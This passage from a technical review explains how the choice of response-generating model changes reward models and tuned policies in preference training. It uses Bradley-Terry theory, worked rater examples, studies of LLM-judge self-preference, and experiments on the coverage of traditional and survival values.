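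The problem grows with the source's leaning. If the two kinds of reply had equal scores, the model would expect secular replies to win in proportion to their number. When a source writes secular replies with probability $s$ and a candidate set holds $k$ replies, the average secular share among sets that contain both kinds is

$$F = \frac{s - s^k}{1 - s^k - (1-s)^k}$$

Xu and colleagues prove that the fitted reward favours religious replies when the share of raters who want a secular reply is below a threshold $F$. The proof assumes that raters care only about the kind of reply, and that the reward model gives all replies of a kind the same score. With sets of four replies, $F$ is about 0.66 if 80% of the source's replies are secular, so the reward favours religious replies even when 60% of raters want secular ones. If the source produces each kind half the time, $F$ is 0.5, and the same 60%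 majority is enough for the reward to favour secular replies. With pairs, $F$ is always 0.5, because every mixed pair contains one reply of each kind.

They also tested this with real text, though GPT-4 simulated the annotators. They collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4 to a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether they saw one answer from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The reward model trained on pairs almost always scored GPT-4's answers higher, but the one trained on sets of four favoured GPT-3.5's. So when raters see more than two replies at once, a difference between sources may come from the loss function rather than the raters.

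### Swapping the third response

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested directly whether a third response can reverse the choice between two others. They took responses from UltraFeedback and used two Llama 3 models as evaluators instead of people. Each evaluator judged responses A, B and C as a set, then A, B and D, with A and B in the same order. A reversal occurred when an evaluator preferred A to B in one set and B to A in the other.

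| Evaluator | Third response shown last | Third response shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Changing the model that generates the responses could have the same effect, since it changes which other responses a reply appears alongside. However, Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often the evaluators would reverse their judgments after a trivial change to the prompt, so some of these reversals may have nothing to do with C or D. Reversals were also more common when the swapped response came first, so the order of the responses matters too. It is unclear whether the reversals favoured any particular kind of response. If they did, they could change which values the reward model learns, whereas random reversals would mostly add noise and shrink the gaps between scores.

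Some evidence suggests that AI models' choices shift consistently depending on the other options available. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found decoy effects when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates, and a compromise effect that was clearer in GPT-4. The study did not use human raters.

### Choices that people do not notice changing

Even when the source of the responses stays the same, raters may not hold firmly to their own choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people online to each compare 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After some choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, the page secretly showed the response the person had rejected, labeled as their choice in the heading.

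Participants missed the swap in 182 of 200 trials, or 91%. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*, and the rate is close to the 87% in the original experiment, which used photographs of faces. In 21% of the swapped trials, people justified the choice with details from the response they had turned down. In another 35%, they didn't report anything wrong but gave a reason that fitted their original choice, so they evidently remembered some of it.

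Wu's result suggests that researchers can't rely on raters' written reasons to check that people applied the same standards to two sources. It doesn't show that the participants would have chosen differently if asked again, let alone that a new response source would have changed their minds, because they made their choices before the swap and Wu did not ask them to judge the same pairs again. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is better evidence of instability.

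The reward models in Wu's study came from a separate experiment that didn't use these participants' choices. Wu trained them on the full Anthropic dataset after randomly swapping the winner and loser in up to half of the pairs. In a model with 86 million parameters, the average gap between the winner's score and the loser's halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, while a model with 2 billion parameters reached that point at about 33%. Accuracy barely changed, falling by 0.9 points in the smaller model with 10% of labels swapped. This matches what Shen and colleagues found with reversed labels.

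Wu also found that swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. If people are least consistent on close calls, a response-generating model that writes closely matched replies could lead to a weaker reward model even though the raters' preferences are the same. This is an inference, since Wu did not vary the response-generating model.

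### AI judges as fixed raters

Researchers can give an AI judge the same instructions for every source and have it judge each pair in a fresh conversation, with no memory of earlier ones. Even then, its judgments can depend on which source wrote the responses.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. This gap ranged from 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Displaying the models' names slightly reduced the bias, so hiding them does not remove it.

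A model may rank its own answers highly because they are good, so it is important to compare its rankings with other judges' rankings of the same answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked it first overall, and its bias by this measure was 0.97 positions.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges compare responses in pairs, which is closer to how developers collect preferences. The judges came from four open-weight model families and compared responses from every pair of families, in both orders. Qwen's judge gave Qwen responses 62.0% support on average, compared with 54.4% from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 points. Across the four families, this difference averaged 6.7 points and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of pairs did not reduce the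 effect.

Other studies disagree about how generally LLM judges favour their own responses. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, while Llama 3 8B scored its own more harshly. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference for any of three model families. Because the findings differ, researchers need to test the judge they plan to use for this bias.

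Self-preference matters most when a candidate set mixes model families. Suppose impartial judges would split evenly between two families' responses, but the chosen judge favours its own family by 6.7 percentage points. It would pick that family 56.7% of the time, and the fitted reward for that family's style would be higher by log(0.567/0.433), or about 0.27. When both candidates come from the same model, self-preference cancels out only if it favours both equally, which it may not. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assign higher probability to text from their own family, and that controlling for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. They don't claim to have shown that predictability causes the effect, but if it does, a judge could also favour the more predictable of two replies from one model.

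The bias can appear again when the judge compares the tuned policies. A policy tuned on replies from the judge's own model family may win because it has picked up a style familiar to the judge. The researchers would then record an effect of the source model that might not appear with human raters.

The order of the responses can also change the judgment. In Awuni and colleagues' study, swapping the two responses changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons. Random errors alone can't explain this, because a judge that picks its preferred response with probability $p$ each time gives two different answers with probability $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 50%. The judges must often have chosen by position, so each pair needs to be judged in both orders.

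### Anchor pairs

Researchers can check for changes in judgment by including *anchor pairs*, which are pairs of replies that stay the same in every arm of the experiment (an arm is the part that uses one source). The replies should come from neither source being compared, and some pairs should contrast the values of interest, such as a religious and a secular reply of similar quality. If raters in both arms make the same choices on these pairs, researchers can more reasonably attribute a difference in the reward models to the responses each source supplied.

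Anchors shown at the start of a session test whether random assignment produced similar groups, while those shown at the end test whether reading one source's replies has changed how people judge. So that nobody judges the same pair twice, half of each group can see one set of anchors first and another set last, and the other half can see the two sets in the opposite order. The wording of the question must stay the same throughout. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed only the wording and obtained preferences that led to different learned behaviour.

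In the earlier design with 200 raters per source, five anchors at each end would give 1,000 judgments per arm at each stage. If about half the choices favour the religious reply, the standard error of the difference between arms is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.25/1000}$, or 0.022. The check could then rule out shifts larger than about 4 or 5 percentage points, though this threshold rises slightly after accounting for each rater making several choices. A non-significant difference from a much smaller sample would be weak evidence that the arms' judgments match. Researchers should also compare the arms pair by pair, because opposite shifts on different pairs can cancel out in the average. They should leave the anchors out of the reward models' training data, because including identical pairs would make the two datasets more alike.

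If the arms agree at the start but not at the end, the source has changed the raters' judgments. This effect differs from that of withholding the replies that some raters wanted. Shorter sessions, or sessions that show every rater replies from both sources, should reduce the change in judgment.

Researchers cannot use anchor pairs to detect how a third candidate affects judgments of the other two. With larger candidate sets, they can keep replies A and B the same and take the third from each source in turn, as Tripathi and colleagues did with C and D. Showing some raters the same three replies twice would provide the missing baseline for how often judgments change when the replies do not.

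The anchors also cannot detect an AI judge's preference for its own model family, because their text is the same in every arm. To detect it, people and judges from other model families need to label a sample of each source's own pairs. If the chosen judge disagrees with them more on one source's pairs than on another's, part of the apparent source effect comes from the judge.

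## When the learned reward depends on which responses were compared

Suppose the anchor pairs show no shift, so each rater's choice between two replies does not depend on what else they have read. The response-generating model can still affect the learned reward by changing how often each pair appears.

The *sampling distribution* μ gives the probability that the source produces each possible reply to a prompt. The *preference matrix* P gives the share $P_{ij}$ of raters who prefer reply $i$ to reply $j$. From here on, P stays fixed and only μ changes.

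### When the source makes no difference

Pukdee and colleagues rewrite the Bradley-Terry loss in a form that makes the role of the source easy to see. For a single prompt, and leaving out a constant, it is proportional to

$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, D\big(P_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(r_i - r_j)\big)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that pair $i$ with $j$, and $D$ is the KL divergence between the raters' actual split and the split that the scores predict. $D$ is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so scores that match every pair minimise the sum whatever the weights are. If no scores can do that, the weights determine which pairs stay wrong.

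So the fitted reward is the same for every source if Bradley-Terry holds exactly for the rater pool, every source can write every response, and the data are unlimited. The reward model must also be able to express the right scores, and the raters must be the ones who pick the winners, though these two premises often go unstated.

The Bradley-Terry model requires odds to multiply, so if one reply beats another at 2 to 1, and that one beats a third at 3 to 1, the first must beat the third at 6 to 1. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one way this could happen. Each response has a single true score, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between a rater's biases on two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. The distribution is unlikely to be the same for every pair when raters'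 personal values affect their judgments, because raters may nearly agree about which of two secular replies is warmer but split into camps over a religious one.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of raters who each follow a different one. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko et al., 2024) gives an extreme case with three raters, whose rankings amount to A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle that no scores can reproduce.

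The assumption that every source can write every response is false for a source that gives only secular replies, like the one in the first example.

Preference datasets are also far from unlimited. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people had compared 130 language models in more than 1.7 million matches, or over 26,000 per model. In preference data, raters usually see each response in only one comparison. That gives N/2 comparisons for N responses, but estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. A reward model can still estimate the scores by generalising from similar text. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can recover the true reward this way, up to a constant, given enough comparisons, if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the true reward varies smoothly with the text's embedding.

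The model may also be unable to express the right scores. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies this problem in DPO, where the policy's own probabilities stand in for the reward. In the paper's example, three responses have true scores of 1, 2 and 0, the raters follow Bradley-Terry exactly, and the data are unlimited. But the policy has only one adjustable parameter, which can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If most comparisons pair the first response with the third, DPO raises the first to match its wins over the third. This lowers the second response, the best of the three, and the average reward ends up lower than before training. If most comparisons instead pair the first response with the second, the policy moves the other way and the best response becomes the most likely. Language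 models have many more parameters, but still far fewer than there are possible responses, so Gopalan and colleagues expect some mismatch to be typical.

Finally, some developers don't ask raters at all and simply treat a strong model's reply as the winner and a weak model's as the loser. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if winners and losers come independently from two distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$, Bradley-Terry fits perfectly, with the score

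$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}$$

A reply that the strong model writes 10% of the time and the weak one 1% of the time therefore scores log 10, or about 2.3. In this case, even a perfect fit doesn't prevent the problem, because the reward consists entirely of the difference between the two sources. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reaches the related conclusion that, whether or not Bradley-Terry holds, DPO training moves probability towards responses that are more common among the winners than the losers.

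### When no set of scores fits

Munos and colleagues prove that if no Bradley-Terry model reproduces the raters' preferences, the best-fitting reward depends on μ, the source of the compared responses. The theorem assumes unlimited data and that both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from μ.

The proof starts from the point where the loss is lowest. There, the scores must satisfy one condition for every response $i$ that the source can write:

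$$\sum_j \mu_j\big(P_{ij} - \sigma(r_i - r_j)\big) = 0$$

The scores must correctly predict how often $i$ beats a random reply from the source, but not necessarily how often it beats each particular reply. The fit can overstate how often $i$ beats one reply as long as it understates how often $i$ beats another, and μ determines how much weight each error gets.

Now suppose the fit is wrong about $i$ and some reply $j$, and a second source writes every reply except $j$ half as often, with the freed probability going to $j$. In the condition for $i$, the error on $j$ now has more weight and all the other errors have half as much. Because the errors cancelled out under the old weights, they can't cancel out under the new ones, so the old scores no longer satisfy the condition. At least one gap between scores has to change. Both sources can write the same set of replies, so missing coverage is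 not the cause.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result for DPO in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. The tuned policy is the same for every source that can write all the responses if and only if Bradley-Terry holds exactly. If a source writes almost nothing but replies $i$ and $j$, the best scores for that source must match the raters' split on that pair. Scores that were best for every source would therefore have to match the raters' split on every pair, which is what Bradley-Terry requires.

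Munos and colleagues attribute this dependence to the reward model scoring one response at a time. Each score is therefore an implicit comparison with the other responses in the training data.

### One hundred raters and three replies

This example reuses the message about a loss, with a new pool of 100 raters and three possible replies. Reply A is religious, B is secular and warm, and C is secular and stiff.

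| Number of raters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 50 | A, B, C |
| 5 | A, C, B |
| 5 | B, A, C |
| 40 | B, C, A |

Adding up the rows gives 55% who prefer A to B, 60% who prefer A to C, and 95% who prefer B to C. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce all three figures. A beats B at odds of about 1.2 to 1 and B beats C at 19 to 1, so A would have to beat C at about 23 to 1, or 96% of the time.

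Suppose source 1 writes the three replies equally often. The μ in the condition is then the same for every reply and drops out, which leaves

$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \sigma(r_A - r_C) = 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15$$

$$\sigma(r_B - r_A) + \sigma(r_B - r_C) = 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40$$

With A's score set to zero, the solution is about 0.37 for B and −1.06 for C, so B, the warm secular reply, scores highest.

Source 2 is a more polished model that seldom writes the stiff reply, with μ = (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). The conditions for A and B become

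$$0.49\big(0.55 - \sigma(r_A - r_B)\big) + 0.02\big(0.60 - \sigma(r_A - r_C)\big) = 0$$

$$0.49\big(0.45 - \sigma(r_B - r_A)\big) + 0.02\big(0.95 - \sigma(r_B - r_C)\big) = 0$$

and the solution is about −0.17 for B and −1.32 for C. Now the religious reply is on top, though no rater has changed their mind about anything.

| | Raters' actual choices | Predicted after source 1 | Predicted after source 2 |
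|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55% | 41% | 54% |
| A beats C | 60% | 74% | 79% |
| B beats C | 95% | 81% | 76% |

With source 1, each pair makes up a third of the comparisons between different replies, and the fit is off by 14 points on all three. With source 2, about 92% of those comparisons are between A and B. The fit is almost exact for that pair but off by 19 points on each of the two rare pairs.

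Shirali and colleagues show a quicker way to find the order: with enough data, the learned scores rank responses by their average win rate against replies from the source. This average is called the *Borda count* in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. The result follows from the condition above, since the fitted win rates must equal the raters' and always rise with the score. If a reply counts as winning half the time against itself, A averages 0.55 and B 0.63 with source 1, while A averages 0.53 and B 0.48 with source 2.

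The order reverses because frequent comparisons with the stiff reply raise B's average much more than A's. Nearly all the raters prefer the warm secular reply to the stiff one, but 40 of them prefer even a stiff secular reply to a religious one. If the source writes A and B equally often, the order flips when the stiff reply makes up one response in eight. The frequency of the stiff reply therefore determines whether the reward favours religious or secular replies, even though none of the 100 raters ranks that reply first.

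### From the reward to the policy

Chen and colleagues mostly study *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), a relative of DPO that does not assume Bradley-Terry. IPO looks for a policy whose replies win as often as possible against replies drawn from μ, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The solution has a closed form:

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot \operatorname{softmax}(\beta P\mu)$$

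The entry of $P\mu$ for reply $i$ is $\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}$, the average win rate from before. The softmax exponentiates β times each entry and rescales the results to sum to one. IPO therefore multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with its average win rate against the source.

Suppose the reference policy writes A, B and C equally often and β is 5. After IPO tuning on data from source 1, the policy writes the religious reply 35% of the time, the warm secular reply 54% and the stiff one 11%. With source 2, the shares are 49%, 40% and 11%. Ordinary RLHF would also give different results for the two sources. Using the two fitted rewards from the example with β = 1, the religious reply's share would go from 36% to 47%.

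The religious reply beats each of the others head to head, so it is what social choice theory calls a *Condorcet winner*. Chen and colleagues prove that no single μ keeps the Condorcet winner on top for every possible preference matrix. For any particular matrix that has one, a μ that produces the winner nearly all the time is enough, because the winner gets 50% against itself and every other reply gets less than 50% against it. But developers would need to know the raters' preferences in advance to choose that μ.

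Chen and colleagues construct preferences with a clear order from best to worst, for which the choice of μ can put the best reply anywhere in the learned ranking except last. The best reply beats every other reply only narrowly, while each of the others almost always beats everything below it. Suppose there are four replies and the source mostly writes the worst one. The second and third replies beat it about 99% of the time and the best reply beats it about 51% of the time, so the learned reward ranks the best reply third. There are also preferences over four replies for which no μ produces the right order.

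The order is safe under a condition called *strong transitivity*. Suppose the replies have an order from best to worst, and take any three of them, $i$ above $j$ above $k$. Strong transitivity requires

$$P_{ik} \ge \max(P_{ij}, P_{jk})$$

so the best of the three must beat the worst at least as often as either of them beats, or loses to, the one in the middle. It follows that a higher-ranked reply does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against *every* opponent, and hence on any weighted average of opponents. Chen and colleagues prove from this that IPO keeps the order for every μ. Since the Bradley-Terry fit ranks replies by the same average, its order should be safe too. Bradley-Terry preferences always satisfy the condition, but it is weaker than Bradley-Terry, so a pool can violate the model and still produce a stable order. In the 100-rater example, A would have to beat C at least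 95% of the time, and it manages only 60%.

Even when the source can't change the ranking of the replies, it can change how strongly the policy favours the top one. Take two good replies with exact Bradley-Terry scores of 1 and 0, and a terrible one with a score of −5. If 90% of the source's replies are terrible and the rest are split evenly between the good ones, the average win rates of the two good replies differ by 0.027, because both beat the terrible reply nearly every time. If 10% are terrible, the difference is 0.208. With β = 5 and a uniform reference policy, a policy trained with IPO would produce the best reply 1.14 times as often as the second-best in the first case and 2.8 times as often in the second. DPO with unlimited data would give the same policy in both cases, because these preferences fit Bradley-Terry exactly.

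Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for IPO. Under strong transitivity, shifting μ towards higher-ranked replies widens the gap between two replies if, roughly, the better one's advantage shows up mainly in comparisons with strong replies. They argue that this is common, since a prompt usually has a few good answers and many bad ones. A stronger response source could then produce a less varied policy from the same raters, and the effect could build up if developers keep collecting new responses from the tuned model.

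### Which order is right

Neither reward in the 100-rater example is obviously a mistake. Source 2 gives the order that majorities support, since most raters prefer A to B. Source 1 favours B, the reply that fewer people dislike, since 40 raters put A last and only 5 put B last. Social choice theorists have long disagreed about which consideration should take priority. In preference training, the response source can determine which one does, without anyone having decided it.

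Shirali and colleagues argue for a different standard, the average of the raters' own reward scores. This standard doesn't depend on μ, and it accounts for how much people care. However, they show that nobody can learn it from anonymous comparisons. For example, we can't tell from the 100 rankings whether the 40 raters who put the religious reply last mildly prefer the others or find it offensive.

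Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use a similar standard and ask how far short of it preference training can fall. They assume that each rater assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses with some random error. *Distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case over all possible pools. If raters pick a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 about 99.3% of the time, any method that uses one comparison per rater has a distortion of at least 2.5, whatever the source of the responses.

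RLHF and DPO can do much worse when training includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy. Their worst-case distortion can then grow exponentially as raters become more reliable. If the two candidates in a pair are not independent draws, as when developers deliberately match one model's reply with another's, the distortion cannot be bounded in terms of the raters' reliability alone. These are worst cases, and the distortion in an ordinary pool may be far smaller.

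### How much this matters for real data

A small change in the source can reverse the order, at least when the raters are almost evenly divided. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large groups of raters and three responses. One group scores the responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4. Raising the third response's share of the samples from 2% to 4%, while keeping the other two equally common, makes the first response rank highest instead of the second. These raters split 49.8% to 50.2% between those two responses. The 100 raters split 55 to 45, and reversing their order took a much larger change in the source.

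Shirali and colleagues also used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated scores for the four answers among Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. When the sampling distribution was uniform, the third answer ranked first overall, although each group ranked it second or third. Moving 20% of the sampling probability between answers changed which one ranked first. The survey respondents each chose a single answer rather than comparing pairs, and the researchers calculated pairwise preferences from a standard model of choice. They also selected this question from among many.

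Chen and colleagues built preference matrices from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on several qualities. For each pair of responses, they picked a quality at random and converted the difference in ratings into a win probability. After filtering, they had 4,924 strongly transitive matrices and 118 with cycles. These counts don't show how often preferences fail to be strongly transitive, because the filtering kept only those two types. Preferences like those of the 100 raters have a clear order without being strongly transitive, so they would not appear in either count. The matrices also reflect conflicts between qualities, such as helpfulness and brevity, rather than between people with different values.

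Collecting more data won't remove the problem. Pukdee and colleagues created two sets of synthetic preferences with the same best-fitting scores, one that obeyed Bradley-Terry and one that did not. As they increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the best-fitting scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when Bradley-Terry held, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it did not, because even the best-fitting scores gave the wrong win rates for many pairs. Preferences from two real sources could also have different best-fitting scores, and more data would then bring each reward model closer to a different set of scores.

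Researchers can check for this before training. They would take three replies, A, B and C, to each of some prompts and have the same pool of raters judge all three pairs. Under Bradley-Terry, the log odds of A over B and of B over C should add up to the log odds of A over C. For the 100 raters, the first two add up to 3.15, but the third is 0.41. If 100 separate raters judged each pair, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.54, so a violation this large would be easy to detect. Detecting smaller violations would take more judgments or many more prompts. Most existing preference datasets can't be used for this check, because their raters saw each response only once.

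## Values that the generator rarely expresses

In the example with 100 raters, both sources wrote all three replies and differed only in how often they wrote each one. Real models may rarely write some of the replies people want. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens, then tuned models on candidates from three sources. Their experiment is the closest so far to the full design, although an AI judge replaces the human raters in the tuning stage.

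### What people chose and what models wrote

The study began with a survey, for which the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), in samples that matched the national population on age, gender, education and region. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a summary of the events of 2020 or for help talking to one's mother. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and picked the best of four short replies to each.

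One reply was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers selected three others from a set the same model wrote to reflect different values, two from opposite ends of a value dimension and a balanced one in between. For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of two that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family ties, authority and national pride, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and openness to social change. In the grief example, the religious reply is traditional and the secular reply is secular-rational. The second dimension runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which prioritise individual autonomy, diversity and environmental protection.

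Participants scored 1 for choosing the secular-rational or self-expression reply, 0.5 for the balanced reply, and 0 for the traditional or survival reply. A participant's position on each dimension is the average of these scores. In all five countries, positions centred on about 0.5 and spread widely in every direction. The distributions were much alike across countries, and positions varied more within countries than between them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts were ordinary. The World Values Survey, by contrast, asks about God, abortion and national pride.

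The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each, at a temperature of 1. A judge based on GPT-4o compared each answer with the survey's balanced reply, and the answers were scored on the same scale. On the survey's own English replies, the judge's labels matched the researchers' 80% of the time on the traditional dimension and 89% on the survival dimension. In English, nearly every model scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side.

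Zhang and colleagues report that these English answers match only 41% of human preference scores. They took the lowest score that any model received on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% were more traditional than every model, more survival-oriented than every model, or both. This method favors the models because it counts a person as matched even if no model is close to them. But the figure also depends on the lowest-scoring models, so one unusual model could change it a lot. The method also compares averages, so it doesn't measure how often a person would find a reply they like.

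The researchers also excluded every choice of the default reply from the survey's scores. That reply usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so counting it would have given one side two of the four options. But people picked the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The American scores therefore exclude most of what Americans chose. When the researchers included these choices, scores shifted towards self-expression but stayed balanced on the traditional dimension.

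Some of the spread between people is also due to chance. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, each participant saw about seven prompts on each, and a typical American would have only about three choices left after removing the defaults. The scores of people who picked at random among the three curated replies would then have a standard deviation of 0.24. Chance widens the spread without moving the average, so it can inflate the 59% but can't explain why the models' scores as a group fall to one side of the people's.

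### Coverage in sets of four

Raters can only choose from the replies they are shown, so *coverage* matters more for preference training than a model's average score. Coverage is how often a candidate set contains at least one reply of a given kind. With four independent samples at a temperature of 1, coverage averaged 15% across models for traditional values and 30% for survival values.

If each reply independently has a probability $p$ of being traditional, a set of $k$ replies has coverage

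$$C = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Coverage of 15% with four replies gives a $p$ of about 4%. At that rate, developers would need 23 replies per prompt to reach 60%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the same $p$ for every prompt. If a model sometimes gives traditional replies to a few prompts but never does for the rest, more samples won't help.

Coverage did not rise steadily with temperature either when Zhang and colleagues compared settings of 0, 1 and one value in between (0.5 in the main text, 0.1 in the appendix). *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) offers an explanation by dividing a response into its intent, meaning the content to be conveyed, and its phrasing. A higher temperature varies both, but mostly the phrasing.

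The language of the prompt had a clearer effect. Models favoured the same values in French, Italian and Portuguese as in English, though less strongly, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values. Asked for an introduction to a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but about free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi. Developers might be able to widen their candidate sets by generating replies in one language and translating them into another, but Zhang and colleagues leave this to future work.

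Their own solution is *negatively correlated sampling*, which generates the candidates together so that including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. They prompted one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and to put a marker before each. The model writes all four in a single output, so each reply can depend on the earlier ones, which isn't possible in separate runs. With this prompt, coverage rose for all four values, though the prompt names none of them. It reached 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

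One of the test prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" In four separate runs, GPT-4o answered "Of course!" every time and asked what was on the user's mind. When prompted to write four replies together, it wrote in one that life isn't all about productivity and in another suggested spending five minutes on the task first. Asking for replies together doesn't always produce this much variety. Qwen2.5-72B happily agreed to chat in all four of its jointly written replies.

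Negative correlation can't account for most of the gain, however. Suppose the new prompt had left each kind of reply exactly as common as before and only spread the replies out better. The best it could do is never put two traditional replies in the same set, which gives coverage of $4p$ when $p$ is at most 1/4. Compared with independent sampling, this multiplies coverage by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-(3/4)^4} \approx 1.46$$

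Spreading the replies perfectly could therefore have raised coverage from 15% to at most 22% for traditional values, and from 30% to at most 44% for survival values. This limit holds even if $p$ varies between prompts and models. The rest of the increase must come from the model writing these replies more often overall, presumably because the prompt asked for diverse values.

The prompt changes both the sampling distribution μ and how replies are grouped into sets. To separate these effects, researchers could ask for diverse values in four independent runs, or ask for four replies in one run without mentioning values.

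### Three sources and four sets of instructions

The tuning experiment used the opening prompts from PRISM, the dataset in which participants rated replies from several models at once. The researchers used 5,463 prompts for training and 608 for testing, with candidates from three sources:

- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, sampled independently at a temperature of 1
- the 21 models that wrote the original PRISM replies
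- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the prompt for diverse values

The researchers replaced the human choices with those of a GPT-4o judge, which picked the reply in each set that best expressed a target value. They repeated this for all four values. On 120 hand-labelled pairs, the judge matched the researchers' labels 85.8% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78.3% on the survival dimension.

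They then tried four ways of using the choices. *Prompt steering* shows the model ten prompts with their chosen replies and involves no training. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the chosen replies. The other two methods both start from the SFT model. One is DPO, and the other is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several replies to a prompt and learns by comparing their rewards. The researchers applied each method to Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

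The outcome measure was the win rate, which is how often the judge rated the tuned model as expressing the target value more than the original model did. A win rate of 50% means no overall change. The table gives the win rates after DPO, first for the 8B model and then for the 70B model.

| Target value | One model | 21 models | One model, diverse-values prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8%, 51.0% | 52.7%, 51.9% | 70.1%, 64.0% |
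| Traditional | 48.9%, 49.8% | 56.3%, 52.9% | 81.2%, 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 67.6%, 59.0% | 63.2%, 61.5% | 95.8%, 87.1% |
| Survival | 50.9%, 58.1% | 61.6%, 60.0% | 80.8%, 85.2% |

Zhang and colleagues say fine-tuning raised win rates from close to chance to around 70–90%. This is roughly right. Across SFT, DPO and GRPO, 16 of the 24 win rates with the diverse-values prompt were between 70% and 90%, and the full range was 55% to 96%. Win rates improved least for secular-rational values, reaching 55% to 70%.

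Using 21 models instead of one helped a little with the values that a single model rarely expresses. Averaged over the three fine-tuning methods and both model sizes, the win rate rose from 52% to 56% for traditional values and from 52% to 62% for survival values, but didn't change for the other two values. The diverse-values prompt gave the highest win rate in every fine-tuning comparison. It did worse only in prompt steering towards survival values, where the 8B model scored 42.8% with examples from the diverse-values prompt and 49.4% with examples from the 21 models.

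The judge followed opposite instructions in different runs, so it can stand in for rater pools with opposite values. A win for traditional values is a loss for secular-rational ones, so the rater effect on a dimension is the sum of the two opposing win rates minus 100%. With the 8B model, DPO and the usual single-model candidates, the effect is 52.8 + 48.9 − 100, or 1.7 points.

| Rater effect after DPO, in points | One model | 21 models | One model, diverse-values prompt |
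|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational against traditional, 8B | 1.7 | 9.0 | 51.3 |
| Secular-rational against traditional, 70B | 0.8 | 4.8 | 45.6 |
| Self-expression against survival, 8B | 18.5 | 24.8 | 76.6 |
| Self-expression against survival, 70B | 17.1 | 21.5 | 72.3 |

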